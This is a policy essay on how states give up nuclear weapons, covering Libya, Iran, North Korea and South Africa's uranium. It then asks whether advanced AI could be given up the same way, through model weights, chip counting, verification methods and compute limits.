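Governments that want another country to disarm usually make both threats and promises. *The Art of Coercion* (2025), a study of pressure on South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, argues that the two interfere with each other, a problem it calls the "assurance dilemma". A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will spare it. But an army on the border, or a new law imposing sanctions, makes the threat more believable and the promise of restraint less believable.

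It gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does, and a remedy for each:

| What the target fears | What the other side can do |
|---|---|
| New demands will follow, with the same punishment attached | Tie each punishment to a single demand |
| A different enemy will attack anyway | Show that it can restrain that enemy |
| A confession will reveal new offenses | Share what it already knows |

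The 2003 talks with Libya fit this well because the Americans and British kept Israel out of them and revealed how much they already knew. According to the book, the invasion of Iraq and the capture of Saddam Hussein led Gaddafi to ask for more assurance rather than give in.

The American record makes such assurances harder to give. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued in 2019 that the United States has punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even when they took steps to limit their programs. That is a little harsh, since some of those steps were partial or came with cheating. The American political system adds to the difficulty. A review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, cites the Iran deal as an example of how tempting it is to abandon commitments made by a president of the other party.

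### North Korea on Libya

North Korea has treated Libya as a warning against disarming. In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said the United States had tricked Libya into disarming with promises of security and better relations, then attacked it. After North Korea's nuclear test in January 2016, state media cited the fates of Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein.

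In 2018, John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, said he had the "Libya model" in mind for North Korea. He meant Libya's quick handover of its weapons program in 2003 and 2004, but the North Koreans took it as a reference to Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011. Kim Kye-gwan, a senior North Korean official, answered that it was absurd to compare his country, which had nuclear weapons, with Libya, which had barely started developing them. Trump then said he was not following the Libya model, but he described that model as the destruction of Libya and suggested that North Korea could expect the same if it refused a deal.

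None of this shows that Libya changed North Korea's mind. North Korea had tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, before NATO bombed Libya. Four months after Gaddafi's death, it agreed to suspend nuclear tests and some enrichment in return for American food aid, though the agreement collapsed within weeks. In June 2018, a month after the quarrel over Libya, Kim Jong Un met Trump and signed a statement about denuclearization. North Korea was still willing to negotiate, but it may have learned from Libya never to hand over everything first. In 2019, Kim offered to close his main nuclear complex in return for relief from most of the sanctions, and the talks broke down when Trump wanted much more.

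North Korea probably learned more about American promises from its own 1994 deal with the United States than from Libya. Under that deal, the Agreed Framework, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. According to Lawrence, the two sides had carried out only part of the deal when it collapsed in 2002, and Americans have since often dismissed it as appeasement that was bound to fail. Each government blamed the other for the collapse.

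### Iran makes a deal anyway

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also spoke about Libya in March 2011, telling a crowd that Gaddafi had put his nuclear equipment on a ship and given it to the West. He invited them to compare Libya's position with Iran's. Four years later, his government accepted strict limits on its nuclear program in a deal with the United States and five other powers.

*The Art of Coercion* explains the Iran nuclear deal by changes in American assurances. The Obama administration made clear that the talks covered only the nuclear program, and it separated nuclear sanctions from those on Iran's missiles and foreign policy. Iran entered the talks only after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded, which is hard to explain if threats alone produced the deal. Iran had also scaled back its weapons work in 2003, without any assurance, out of fear after the invasion of Iraq,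 but it moved some of that work into forms it could more easily deny.

Iran's 2015 deal was also very different from Libya's. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium but kept about 5,000 centrifuges running and stored thousands more at home. It had insisted on its right to enrich uranium for years before Gaddafi fell, so his fate may not explain these terms.

The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. In Spaniel's model, a deal holds because the disarmed state can revive its program if the other side breaks its promise. Iran did so, but that prospect had not stopped Trump from leaving, because he thought pressure would get him a better deal.

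### Two attacks during negotiations

The United States and Iran began new talks in April 2025, and Trump set a 60-day deadline. That month Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he would accept an agreement only if it followed the Libyan example, with Americans going in to blow up the facilities and dismantle the equipment. On June 13, just after the deadline passed and two days before the next round of talks, Israel attacked Iran. The United States soon joined in, bombing three nuclear sites.

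Talks resumed in February 2026 and were still going on when the United States and Israel started a much larger war on February 28 and killed Khamenei. They justified the war partly by Iran's nuclear program, although the strikes of 2025 had already destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to be operating. That fits poorly with a model in which the rival attacks because a bomb seems imminent.

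In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum, and the head of the IAEA expected to send his inspectors back, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran promised not to procure or develop nuclear weapons, and the two sides allowed 60 days to work out the rest. The Dominican Republic Post's *Iran's enriched uranium re-emerges as point of contention in US talks* (2026) reports that analysts blamed the failure on conflicting interpretations of the text. The ceasefire had already collapsed on July 8, when Iran attacked merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

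The memorandum had dealt mainly with the strait and the American blockade of Iranian ports. Concessions on these are easier to trade than uranium because either side can reimpose its blockade if the other cheats. But because blockades are so easy to reimpose, such a deal is also fragile, and this one lasted three weeks.

### The missing uranium

Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). That stockpile contained about 265 kg of U-235, more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran can say how much survived or where it is. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the attacks. In the quarter before its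 November board meeting, the agency inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that there was no technical obstacle to inspections and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that they were blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iranian state media. Iran would have an obvious reason to hide a weapons program if it had one, but it has reason to resist inspections even if it doesn't, because telling inspectors where its uranium is could reveal to its enemies where to bomb.

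In October, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's national security council, said that talks would not begin until the United States took steps to build trust. In November, he said that Iran would not remove "a single atom" of enriched material from the country. Iran wanted the blockade lifted, sanctions waived and its frozen money released, while Trump wanted an end to all enrichment. In the model's terms, Iran is asking for a larger *b* because it thinks *p* is very low.

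Israel lowers *p* further. In July Netanyahu said that Iran's government must fall or become weak enough to abandon its nuclear ambitions, according to Israel National News' *Netanyahu* (2026), and in October he repeated his pledge to topple it. If Israel means to topple the government whether or not Iran gives up its uranium, an American promise is worth little unless the United States can also restrain Israel.

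Iran's refusal to export its uranium is better evidence of a changed policy than any speech about Libya, because Iran sent most of its stock abroad in 2015. But Iran's own experience since then is enough to explain the change without Libya. The refusal may also be partly a bargaining position. El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026) reports that on November 21 the foreign minister said Iran could accept a deal on the uranium if it stayed in the country and the terms met Iran's needs. Diluting it at home, for example, would set back any bomb and still leave Iran with uranium to withhold. The same day, webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled over the stockpile.

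Netanyahu said in October that Mojtaba Khamenei had ordered Iran to build a nuclear weapon, in remarks that the commentator Mairav Zonszein shared on social media. She replied that Netanyahu had helped bring this about by pressing the United States to leave the 2015 nuclear deal and then killing a leader who had chosen to stop short of a bomb. Netanyahu was arguing for the overthrow of Iran's government at the time, so his claim alone is weak evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb, and Iranian officials continue to deny wanting one.

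Iranians who want a nuclear weapon can now argue that negotiating didn't protect their country and that a finished weapon might have. Their opponents can answer that coming so close to a weapon without having one gave Israel and the United States a reason to attack. A change in public opinion doesn't necessarily change policy. In Ukraine, for example, support for a bomb rose after 2014, but the country stayed in the NPT.

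## What capability remains after the weapons are gone?

A state that gives up nuclear weapons may still have nuclear material, plants that can make more of it, people who know how to do the work, and records such as drawings and test results. Together these largely determine the state's latency, or how quickly it could build a weapon if its government changed its mind. Engineers' knowledge is the hardest to remove, and a government can do little more than stop training new engineers.

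| State | Material | Plants | People and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Hundreds of kilograms of HEU | No working enrichment plant; one planned | Engineers from a program that ended in 1990; most weapon records destroyed |
| Argentina and Brazil | Mostly natural and low-enriched uranium, and spent fuel | Working enrichment plants | Enrichment engineers, but nobody who has built a bomb |
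| Kazakhstan | Some HEU | Uranium mines and a fuel plant; no enrichment | Fuel specialists |
| Ukraine | Reactor fuel and spent fuel | Nuclear power stations; no enrichment | Missile and guidance engineers |
| Belarus | Some HEU | No enrichment | No weapons program of its own |
| Libya | Uranium ore concentrate | None | Technicians who never completed a cascade; drawings surrendered |

Of the seven, only Argentina and Brazil are among the 14 countries that operate enrichment plants, according to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*, a survey by an international panel of researchers. They could in principle make bomb material without building anything new, although inspectors monitor the plants. Ukraine's spent fuel contains plutonium, but the country has no reprocessing plant to extract it. The Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear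 explosives*, an investigation by an American news organization, reports that Kazakhstan, Belarus and South Africa were among the ten non-nuclear states that still had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon in 2015. The uranium in Kazakhstan and Belarus was mostly in forms that would be hard to use, but much of South Africa's was easier to use.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa does not publish how much highly enriched uranium (HEU) it has. In 2024 its energy minister confirmed that the stockpile still existed but treated the enrichment level as secret, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says* (2024). *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) gives the most detailed public estimate, 700 to 750 kg at the end of 2014. More than half had been inside a reactor, as fuel or to make medical isotopes, and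 would need chemical processing before it could be used in a weapon. The most usable part was 220 to 250 kg of fresh uranium enriched to about 80% or 90%.

That estimate is old, but the amount has probably changed little. South Africa finished switching its isotope production to low-enriched uranium in August 2017, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2019), so it no longer has a regular use for HEU.

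The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg of U-235, not 25 kg of uranium, so the first step is to work out how much U-235 the fresh uranium contains. These figures use Albright's estimates:

| Fresh uranium | Total weight | U-235 in it |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% enriched | 129 kg | 116 kg |
| About 80% enriched | 90–124 kg | 72–99 kg |
| Together | 219–253 kg | 188–215 kg |

Dividing the last figure by 25 gives between 7.5 and 8.6 significant quantities. The significant quantity is a threshold for inspectors, so losing even an eighth of this uranium would be serious. South Africa's own design used much more material per bomb. Its seven cores held 385 kg of HEU, or 55 kg each, so the fresh uranium would be enough for about four bombs of the old type rather than eight. A more efficient design would need less. These figures do not show whether the country could still make the other parts.

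From 1994 to 2009, South Africa used roughly 225 kg of its 90% enriched uranium, about half of what its weapons program once had, as fuel in the SAFARI-1 research reactor.

### The break-in at Pelindaba

South Africa keeps the fresh uranium in a basement vault at Pelindaba, the nuclear center near Pretoria. Shortly after midnight on November 8, 2007, four armed men cut through the center's electrified fence. One disabled alarms and cut a communications cable. The men walked three-quarters of a mile uphill to the fire station, took a ladder from a fire truck and climbed to the emergency control center. Around the same time, a second group broke through the fence about a mile away.

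The supervisor scheduled for duty, who used a wheelchair, had gone to a party. His replacement had brought her dog and her fiancé, an off-duty firefighter. The dog barked, and she phoned for help. The raiders shot her fiancé in the chest, but he survived. They fled with a computer and never reached the vault.

Police never charged anyone over the Pelindaba break-in, and nobody has established what the raiders wanted. South African officials called it a burglary. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in* reports that the IAEA sent experts, who found "no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas were under any threat". But South Africa had to approve that statement before the agency could publish it, according to the Center for Public Integrity. A confidential report for the company that runs Pelindaba concluded that the raiders had inside help and were probably after the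 uranium. South African intelligence files blamed China, according to Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables*.

The raiders clearly knew the security system, which makes an ordinary burglary hard to believe. But they went to the control center, and the evidence that they meant to go on to the vault is circumstantial. Either way, the raid showed that the uranium could be dangerous whatever South Africa intended, because someone might steal it.

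### Washington asks for it

The United States had wanted the highly enriched uranium (HEU) out of South Africa since the bombs were dismantled, and it pressed harder after the raid. In August 2011 President Barack Obama wrote to President Jacob Zuma, proposing that South Africa turn the HEU into safer reactor fuel with American help. Zuma refused. In 2013 Obama asked only for the HEU in old reactor fuel, and offered 350 kg of fresh low-enriched fuel worth $5 million in exchange. Zuma never accepted that offer either.

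South African officials gave the Center for Public Integrity several reasons for keeping the HEU. Stumpf, who had run the dismantling, asked why the country would give away something that had earned it so much foreign currency. That argument was good while South Africa needed HEU to make isotopes, but it is much weaker now. Others hoped that someone would find a new commercial use for the uranium. Some complained privately that Washington didn't trust Africans with nuclear material. South Africans also treated latency as worth having in itself, saying that keeping the uranium gave their country the standing of a state like Japan, which could build a bomb but hasn't.

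Abdul Minty, for years South Africa's chief nuclear diplomat, objected to being lectured by a nuclear power. "People who smoke can't tell someone else not to smoke," he said. He has a point about scale, since non-nuclear states held about 4 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). About 1,100 tonnes were in weapons or available for them. But the risk of theft also depends on how well the material is guarded. The United States was not well placed to lecture others about security either, because in 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists had broken into a site in Tennessee that stores weapons-grade uranium.

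The two governments did agree on better security. The United States paid $8 million toward it and threatened to withhold reactor fuel if South Africa refused. The uranium is still in South Africa, which has neither diluted it nor sent it to the United States, according to an official reply published by People's Assembly, a website that follows the country's parliament. The IAEA monitors the uranium remotely around the clock and makes planned and unplanned visits.

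Highly enriched uranium can be hard to remove even when its owner has no say. Kelley recalls that inspectors struggled to get it out of Iraq in 1993 because environmental groups in France and Russia objected to importing what they called nuclear waste.

### A new plant from an old program

South Africa shut the Y Plant in 1990, but some of the expertise behind its enrichment program survived. In October 2026 the state nuclear company, Necsa, signed an agreement with a private firm, Quantum Leap Energy, to build an enrichment plant at Pelindaba. The firm's parent company traces its origins to the country's 1980s enrichment program, according to World Nuclear News' *Joint venture to produce HALEU in South Africa* (2026). Workers are refurbishing a building that housed an earlier test facility.

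The plant would make fuel containing 5% to 20% U-235 for advanced reactors. This is legal, and safeguards would cover it. But as with Brazil's submarine fuel, uranium near the top of that range has already undergone most of the enrichment needed for a weapon. If the plant opens, South Africa will again have both HEU and a way to enrich more uranium, more than 35 years after it gave up the bomb. It would still need people who could make the rest of the weapon.

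### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that the ability to design nuclear weapons can be lost. It distinguishes between explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, and tacit knowledge, which they learn by doing, as with riding a bicycle. If weapon design depends on tacit knowledge, and designers retire without training successors, a later government would have to reinvent much of what the designers knew.

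*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* presents the evidence to newspaper readers. Physicists on the wartime American project expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. One of them, Eugene Wigner, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

The Soviet Union took four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it, despite having a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, excellent physicists and Stalin's full support. Britain also took longer than the American project, even though several British scientists had worked on that project. Decades later, American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their huge computer programs could not replace human judgment. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced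 designers, and the number was falling.

The Soviet example is weaker than it looks. The country also had to build a plutonium industry while recovering from a war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, so nobody can tell how much of the four years went into relearning design skills. Libya is arguably a better example, since its engineers failed even with imported machines and a supplier who offered training.

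One objection is that a basic bomb is much simpler than the weapons those American designers worked on. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. It chose them because they knew nothing about the subject, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They produced a design, though only on paper. South Africa's engineers also had a device ready before they had the uranium for it. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take shortcuts could make a crude device fairly quickly. Their argument is stronger for a dependable arsenal, which took South Africa much longer than its first device.

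Documents can also last longer than the people who wrote them. South Africa destroyed most of its documents, but copies of Pakistani drawings reached Libya through a smuggling network, and nobody can be sure that every copy is gone. The Soviet case suggests that documents save a new team some work but do not make it competent.

The third objection is that anyone starting again would have better tools than the first generation did. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that simulation software, modern manufacturing and especially AI could replace some of the experience that once took years to acquire. AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models good at science and engineering in general, so they can produce tools useful to weapon designers without intending to. This is a serious problem for MacKenzie and Spinardi, who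 assumed that a skill is lost when the people who have it die. Allison and Herzog also model the competition between tools for hiding a weapons program and tools for detecting one, but they chose the starting values themselves, so the model cannot show how soon the tools for hiding might become more effective than the tools for detection.

A state with better tools still needs uranium. Allison and Herzog point out that enrichment and reprocessing usually need large facilities or give off detectable traces, while the final work on a weapon can be done in a small laboratory. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on nuclear material. If AI makes design skills easier to replace, controlling that material will matter even more.

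### How irreversible is irreversible?

In 2000 the members of the NPT agreed that nuclear disarmament should be irreversible, which is impossible if taken literally. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that a disarmed state could probably rearm if it were determined to, whatever the time, difficulty and cost. Recent work therefore treats irreversibility as a matter of degree.

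Ritchie builds on a 2011 study for VERTIC, which ranked disarmament by how costly and difficult it would be to undo. At the low end, a state takes its weapons apart but keeps the components and everything else. At the high end, it gives up all its weapons and the means of producing them. Ritchie extends the scale to limits on civilian enrichment and even on nuclear power, because a large nuclear industry makes it easier for a country to rearm. Such limits would conflict with the right to peaceful nuclear energy that the NPT promises its members, and few governments would accept them.

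Ritchie also separates the capacity to rearm from the intention to do so. A weapons complex needs money, recruits, working institutions and politicians who believe in it, and it starts to decay when it loses them. South Africa has taken steps on both capacity and intention. In 1993 it passed a law banning itself from developing nuclear weapons, and in 2019 it ratified the treaty prohibiting them, according to NTI. His account is speculative for the major powers, since none has disarmed. Intentions can also change much faster than a country can build a plant, as the polls in Ukraine after 2014 suggest.

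Rollback therefore gives other countries time and warning. Libya would have to start almost from nothing. Ukraine and Kazakhstan would need to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant to make bomb material, which would take years and be hard to hide. Argentina and Brazil already have plants, but they would have to get past each other's inspectors and the IAEA's, then learn to build a weapon. South Africa already has bomb material and could skip that step, so warning would have to come mainly from the cameras, seals and inspectors at the one vault where it is stored. Seals alone would not be enough. Roger Johnston, a physicist who studied nuclear security for the US government, tested 850 seals with his team over two decades and concluded that people could defeat every one.

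All seven countries would need longer to build a bomb now than before rollback, and other governments are more likely to detect an attempt. That likelihood depends on inspectors keeping their access, which Iran has largely denied them since June 2025.

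## Could states give up advanced AI in the same way?

A state that wanted to give up advanced AI would have to deal with its trained models, the chips that train and run them, and its researchers' knowledge of how to build more models. "Advanced AI" here means the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software and carry out research. Inspectors can count chips, much as they measure uranium. Trained models are harder to give up than bombs because anyone who has a model can copy it.

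A company trains an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips. The calculations gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

| | Model weights | Chips and data centers | Research knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest nuclear counterpart | Finished bombs | Uranium and enrichment plants | Weapon designers' skills |
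| Copying | Easy, as with any file; nobody can copy a bomb | Takes an advanced chip factory, as HEU takes an enrichment plant | Spreads through papers and people changing jobs; most weapon design is secret |
| Detection | Very hard; a model fits on a few storage drives | Easier for large sites, but chips aren't radioactive | Very hard for both |
| Civilian value | High; bombs have almost none | High; enriched uranium also fuels power stations | High; weapon design has little |
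| Holders | A few companies for the best models, anyone for published ones; nine states have bombs | Many companies and governments; 14 countries enrich uranium | Researchers at many companies and universities; weapon designers are few |

The biggest difference may be AI's civilian value. De Klerk could scrap six bombs without anyone in South Africa losing something they used. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He sells the technology and may be too optimistic, but a government that believes even part of this would be giving up much more than a weapon. Most of the proposals below would therefore limit how capable the next models become, or how fast they improve, and leave existing ones in use.

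### No one can recall a published model

On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. A month later it led all models with published weights on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If Moonshot and the Chinese government decided to give the model up, they could delete their own copies and take down the download page, but they could do nothing about the copies on other people's computers. Ukraine, by contrast, had no warheads left after its last shipment.

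The closest nuclear parallel to a downloadable AI model is the set of weapon drawings that Libya got from Khan's network. The drawings were easy to copy too, but Libya still needed uranium, centrifuge rotors and years of engineering to use them. A downloaded model works right away, on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

Weights that a company keeps private are easier to control, but it would be hard to verify that the company had deleted every copy. At South Africa's enrichment plant, a large enough theft of uranium would have left a discrepancy between the amount that went in and the amount that came out. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so it creates no similar discrepancy for inspectors to detect.

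Research knowledge also leaks. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the wartime American bomb project. Ord expects the key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate even under such strict security, so rival teams would stay close behind. Some of what AI researchers know is tacit, like the skills of bomb designers, and might fade if the work stopped. But the models already published could help anyone who started again.

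### Withdrawing a product is not losing a capability

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article by Michael Aaron Cody. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

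The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a national security review, as Brittany Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards and restored the models the next day.

Anthropic could restore the models so quickly because it had lost only permission to offer them and still had the weights, chips and staff. South Africa would have been in a similar position if it had locked its bombs in a vault and promised not to open it. Anthropic would have lost the capability only if it had deleted every copy of the weights and stopped training replacements. Cody adds that the order was hard to sustain while other companies offered comparable models.

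The episode also weakens the common argument that governments can't control AI because private companies build it, since one letter was enough here. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner describes what has followed as a "de facto" licensing system for AI models, though the June executive order behind it called for a voluntary framework. The administration had not published the framework by October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. A treaty might depend on whether they can, because foreign inspectors could need that access.

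### Counting chips instead of models

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to control, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works out how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty. It assumes that each side has the money and skill of a major state and may try to cheat.

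The first task is to find the chips. Each government would declare its data centers, and foreign inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removed any. Governments could start now if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

A less intrusive method would have each chip answer signals from servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 km of the server. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. This method therefore needs chips that are harder to tamper with.

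Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers, which may be hard to spot. A developer can also split one training run among many sites. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, so monitors could start counting them at the factory. They would still have to locate the chips already sold, partly by relying on what each government declared.

The second task is to check that the known chips are not training a forbidden model. Data centers would log what their chips did, and inspectors would test whether the logs were accurate. The operator would then have to show that any unexplained chip time was too little to train a forbidden model.

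This has the same weakness as the uranium balance at South Africa's Y Plant. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for their work to within 5%. The unaccounted-for 5% equals the work of 5,000 chips running around the clock. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 as an example of a fairly small group of chips that could join others in a secret training run.

Inspectors could check a log by repeating some of the declared work, but they would need a data center that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. In one example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors could confirm the limit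 by examining the hardware, without seeing the company's code.

They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each chip and check its activity, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

The third task is to make sure that inspectors run safety tests on the right model and that neither side steals secrets in the process. Some chips can already run code that both sides have approved while hiding the data from them, but these chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined government. Even with secure chips, a test is only useful if it measures what matters, and Scher and Thiergart think the science of testing AI is still immature.

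They conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. But most of the methods they describe need years of research first, so governments would need physical access to make up for the missing technology.

### Six ways to catch a violation

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors must check that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. These two checks correspond to correctness and completeness in nuclear safeguards. The paper proposes six largely independent ways of checking, so that a government could rely on the others if one failed.

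| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and a government may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters measure things such as power use, and trusted computers repeat some of the work | Unsolved technical problems, and the trusted computers don't exist yet |
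| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments spy on each other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three need no new technology, and informants helped the CIA expose the nuclear programs in Taiwan and Libya. But people can keep secrets for a long time, as South Africa's bomb makers did.

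The first three would give inspectors more direct evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers have made much more progress. Their proposal also covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Leaving out smaller projects matters more if training a capable model keeps getting cheaper.

Counting chips is also much easier than measuring how dangerous a model is. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that a US-Soviet treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can yet tell a harmful model from a harmless one, so negotiators tend to limit the amount of computing used to train a model instead.

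### A fixed limit gets weaker every year

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. The table applies that estimate to a made-up capability that takes 36 units of computing today, or 36,000 chips running for three months.

| | Today | In one year | In two years |
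|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed | 36 units | 6 units | 1 unit |
| Chips needed for a three-month run | 36,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |

A limit of 10 units would rule out this capability today but allow it within a year. In two years a developer would need only about a thousand chips, at or below the bottom of the range Baker and colleagues had in mind. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall this quickly. A better design needs less than the 55 kg in each of South Africa's bombs, but nobody can keep cutting the amount sixfold every year.

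Anthropic's figures suggest this is already a practical problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Most of the models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

SB 53, a California AI bill that Anthropic supported, used that number as the threshold for regulation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that such a limit alone could miss some highly capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. Efficiency gains of sixfold a year would cancel out that tenfold cut in about 15 months.

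On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Another user replied that Anthropic's claim covered only *most* of its models, so its strongest ones may have used more. The correction is fair, but it only delays the problem, because developers could use the next generation of algorithms to train equally strong models with less.

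A better reply is that finding new algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

**software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

If a treaty cut research compute to a tenth and labor, both human and AI, stayed the same, progress would slow to about 35% of its previous rate. In the example above, the 36 units would fall to about 10 in two years instead of to 1. Labor would have to grow more than sixfold to offset the cut. AI could supply some of that labor, but it needs chips too. The formula is a simplification, and nobody has tested it against such a deep cut. Still, it suggests that a treaty should limit the chips a company uses for research as well as the size of any one training run.

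Negotiators would then have to define which research counts as improving AI capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower rule that leaves companies free to do safety research, but they would rather restrict some harmless work than let companies relabel forbidden work as permitted. Argentina and Brazil made a similar choice when they banned "peaceful" nuclear explosives along with bombs.

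Limits could also be based on a measure of the models themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that the measure leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. So a company could stay under the limit and still make its model much more capable.

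### What nuclear history is good for

Critics of the nuclear analogy say that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes too fast for treaties. Several works in Hatz's review add that people disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima showed everyone what a nuclear bomb could do. Many doubt that an "IAEA for AI" could work, partly because the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules.

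Hatz answers that researchers can learn from nuclear history even where the two technologies differ. It gives them theories about deterrence and arms races, and examples of what to avoid. In 1946, for example, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international organization would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. One reviewed work concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The plan is also evidence that governments sometimes consider very ambitious ideas, at least for a few years after a shock.

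This is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that the same methods would work for AI. The review covers only works that try to learn from the nuclear case, so it mostly leaves out researchers who find the comparison useless. The differences matter a great deal for the narrower question of giving up a capability. The strongest similarity is between chips and fissile material, but one work that makes this comparison warns that published model weights could undermine controls on chips.

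### Great powers and their companies

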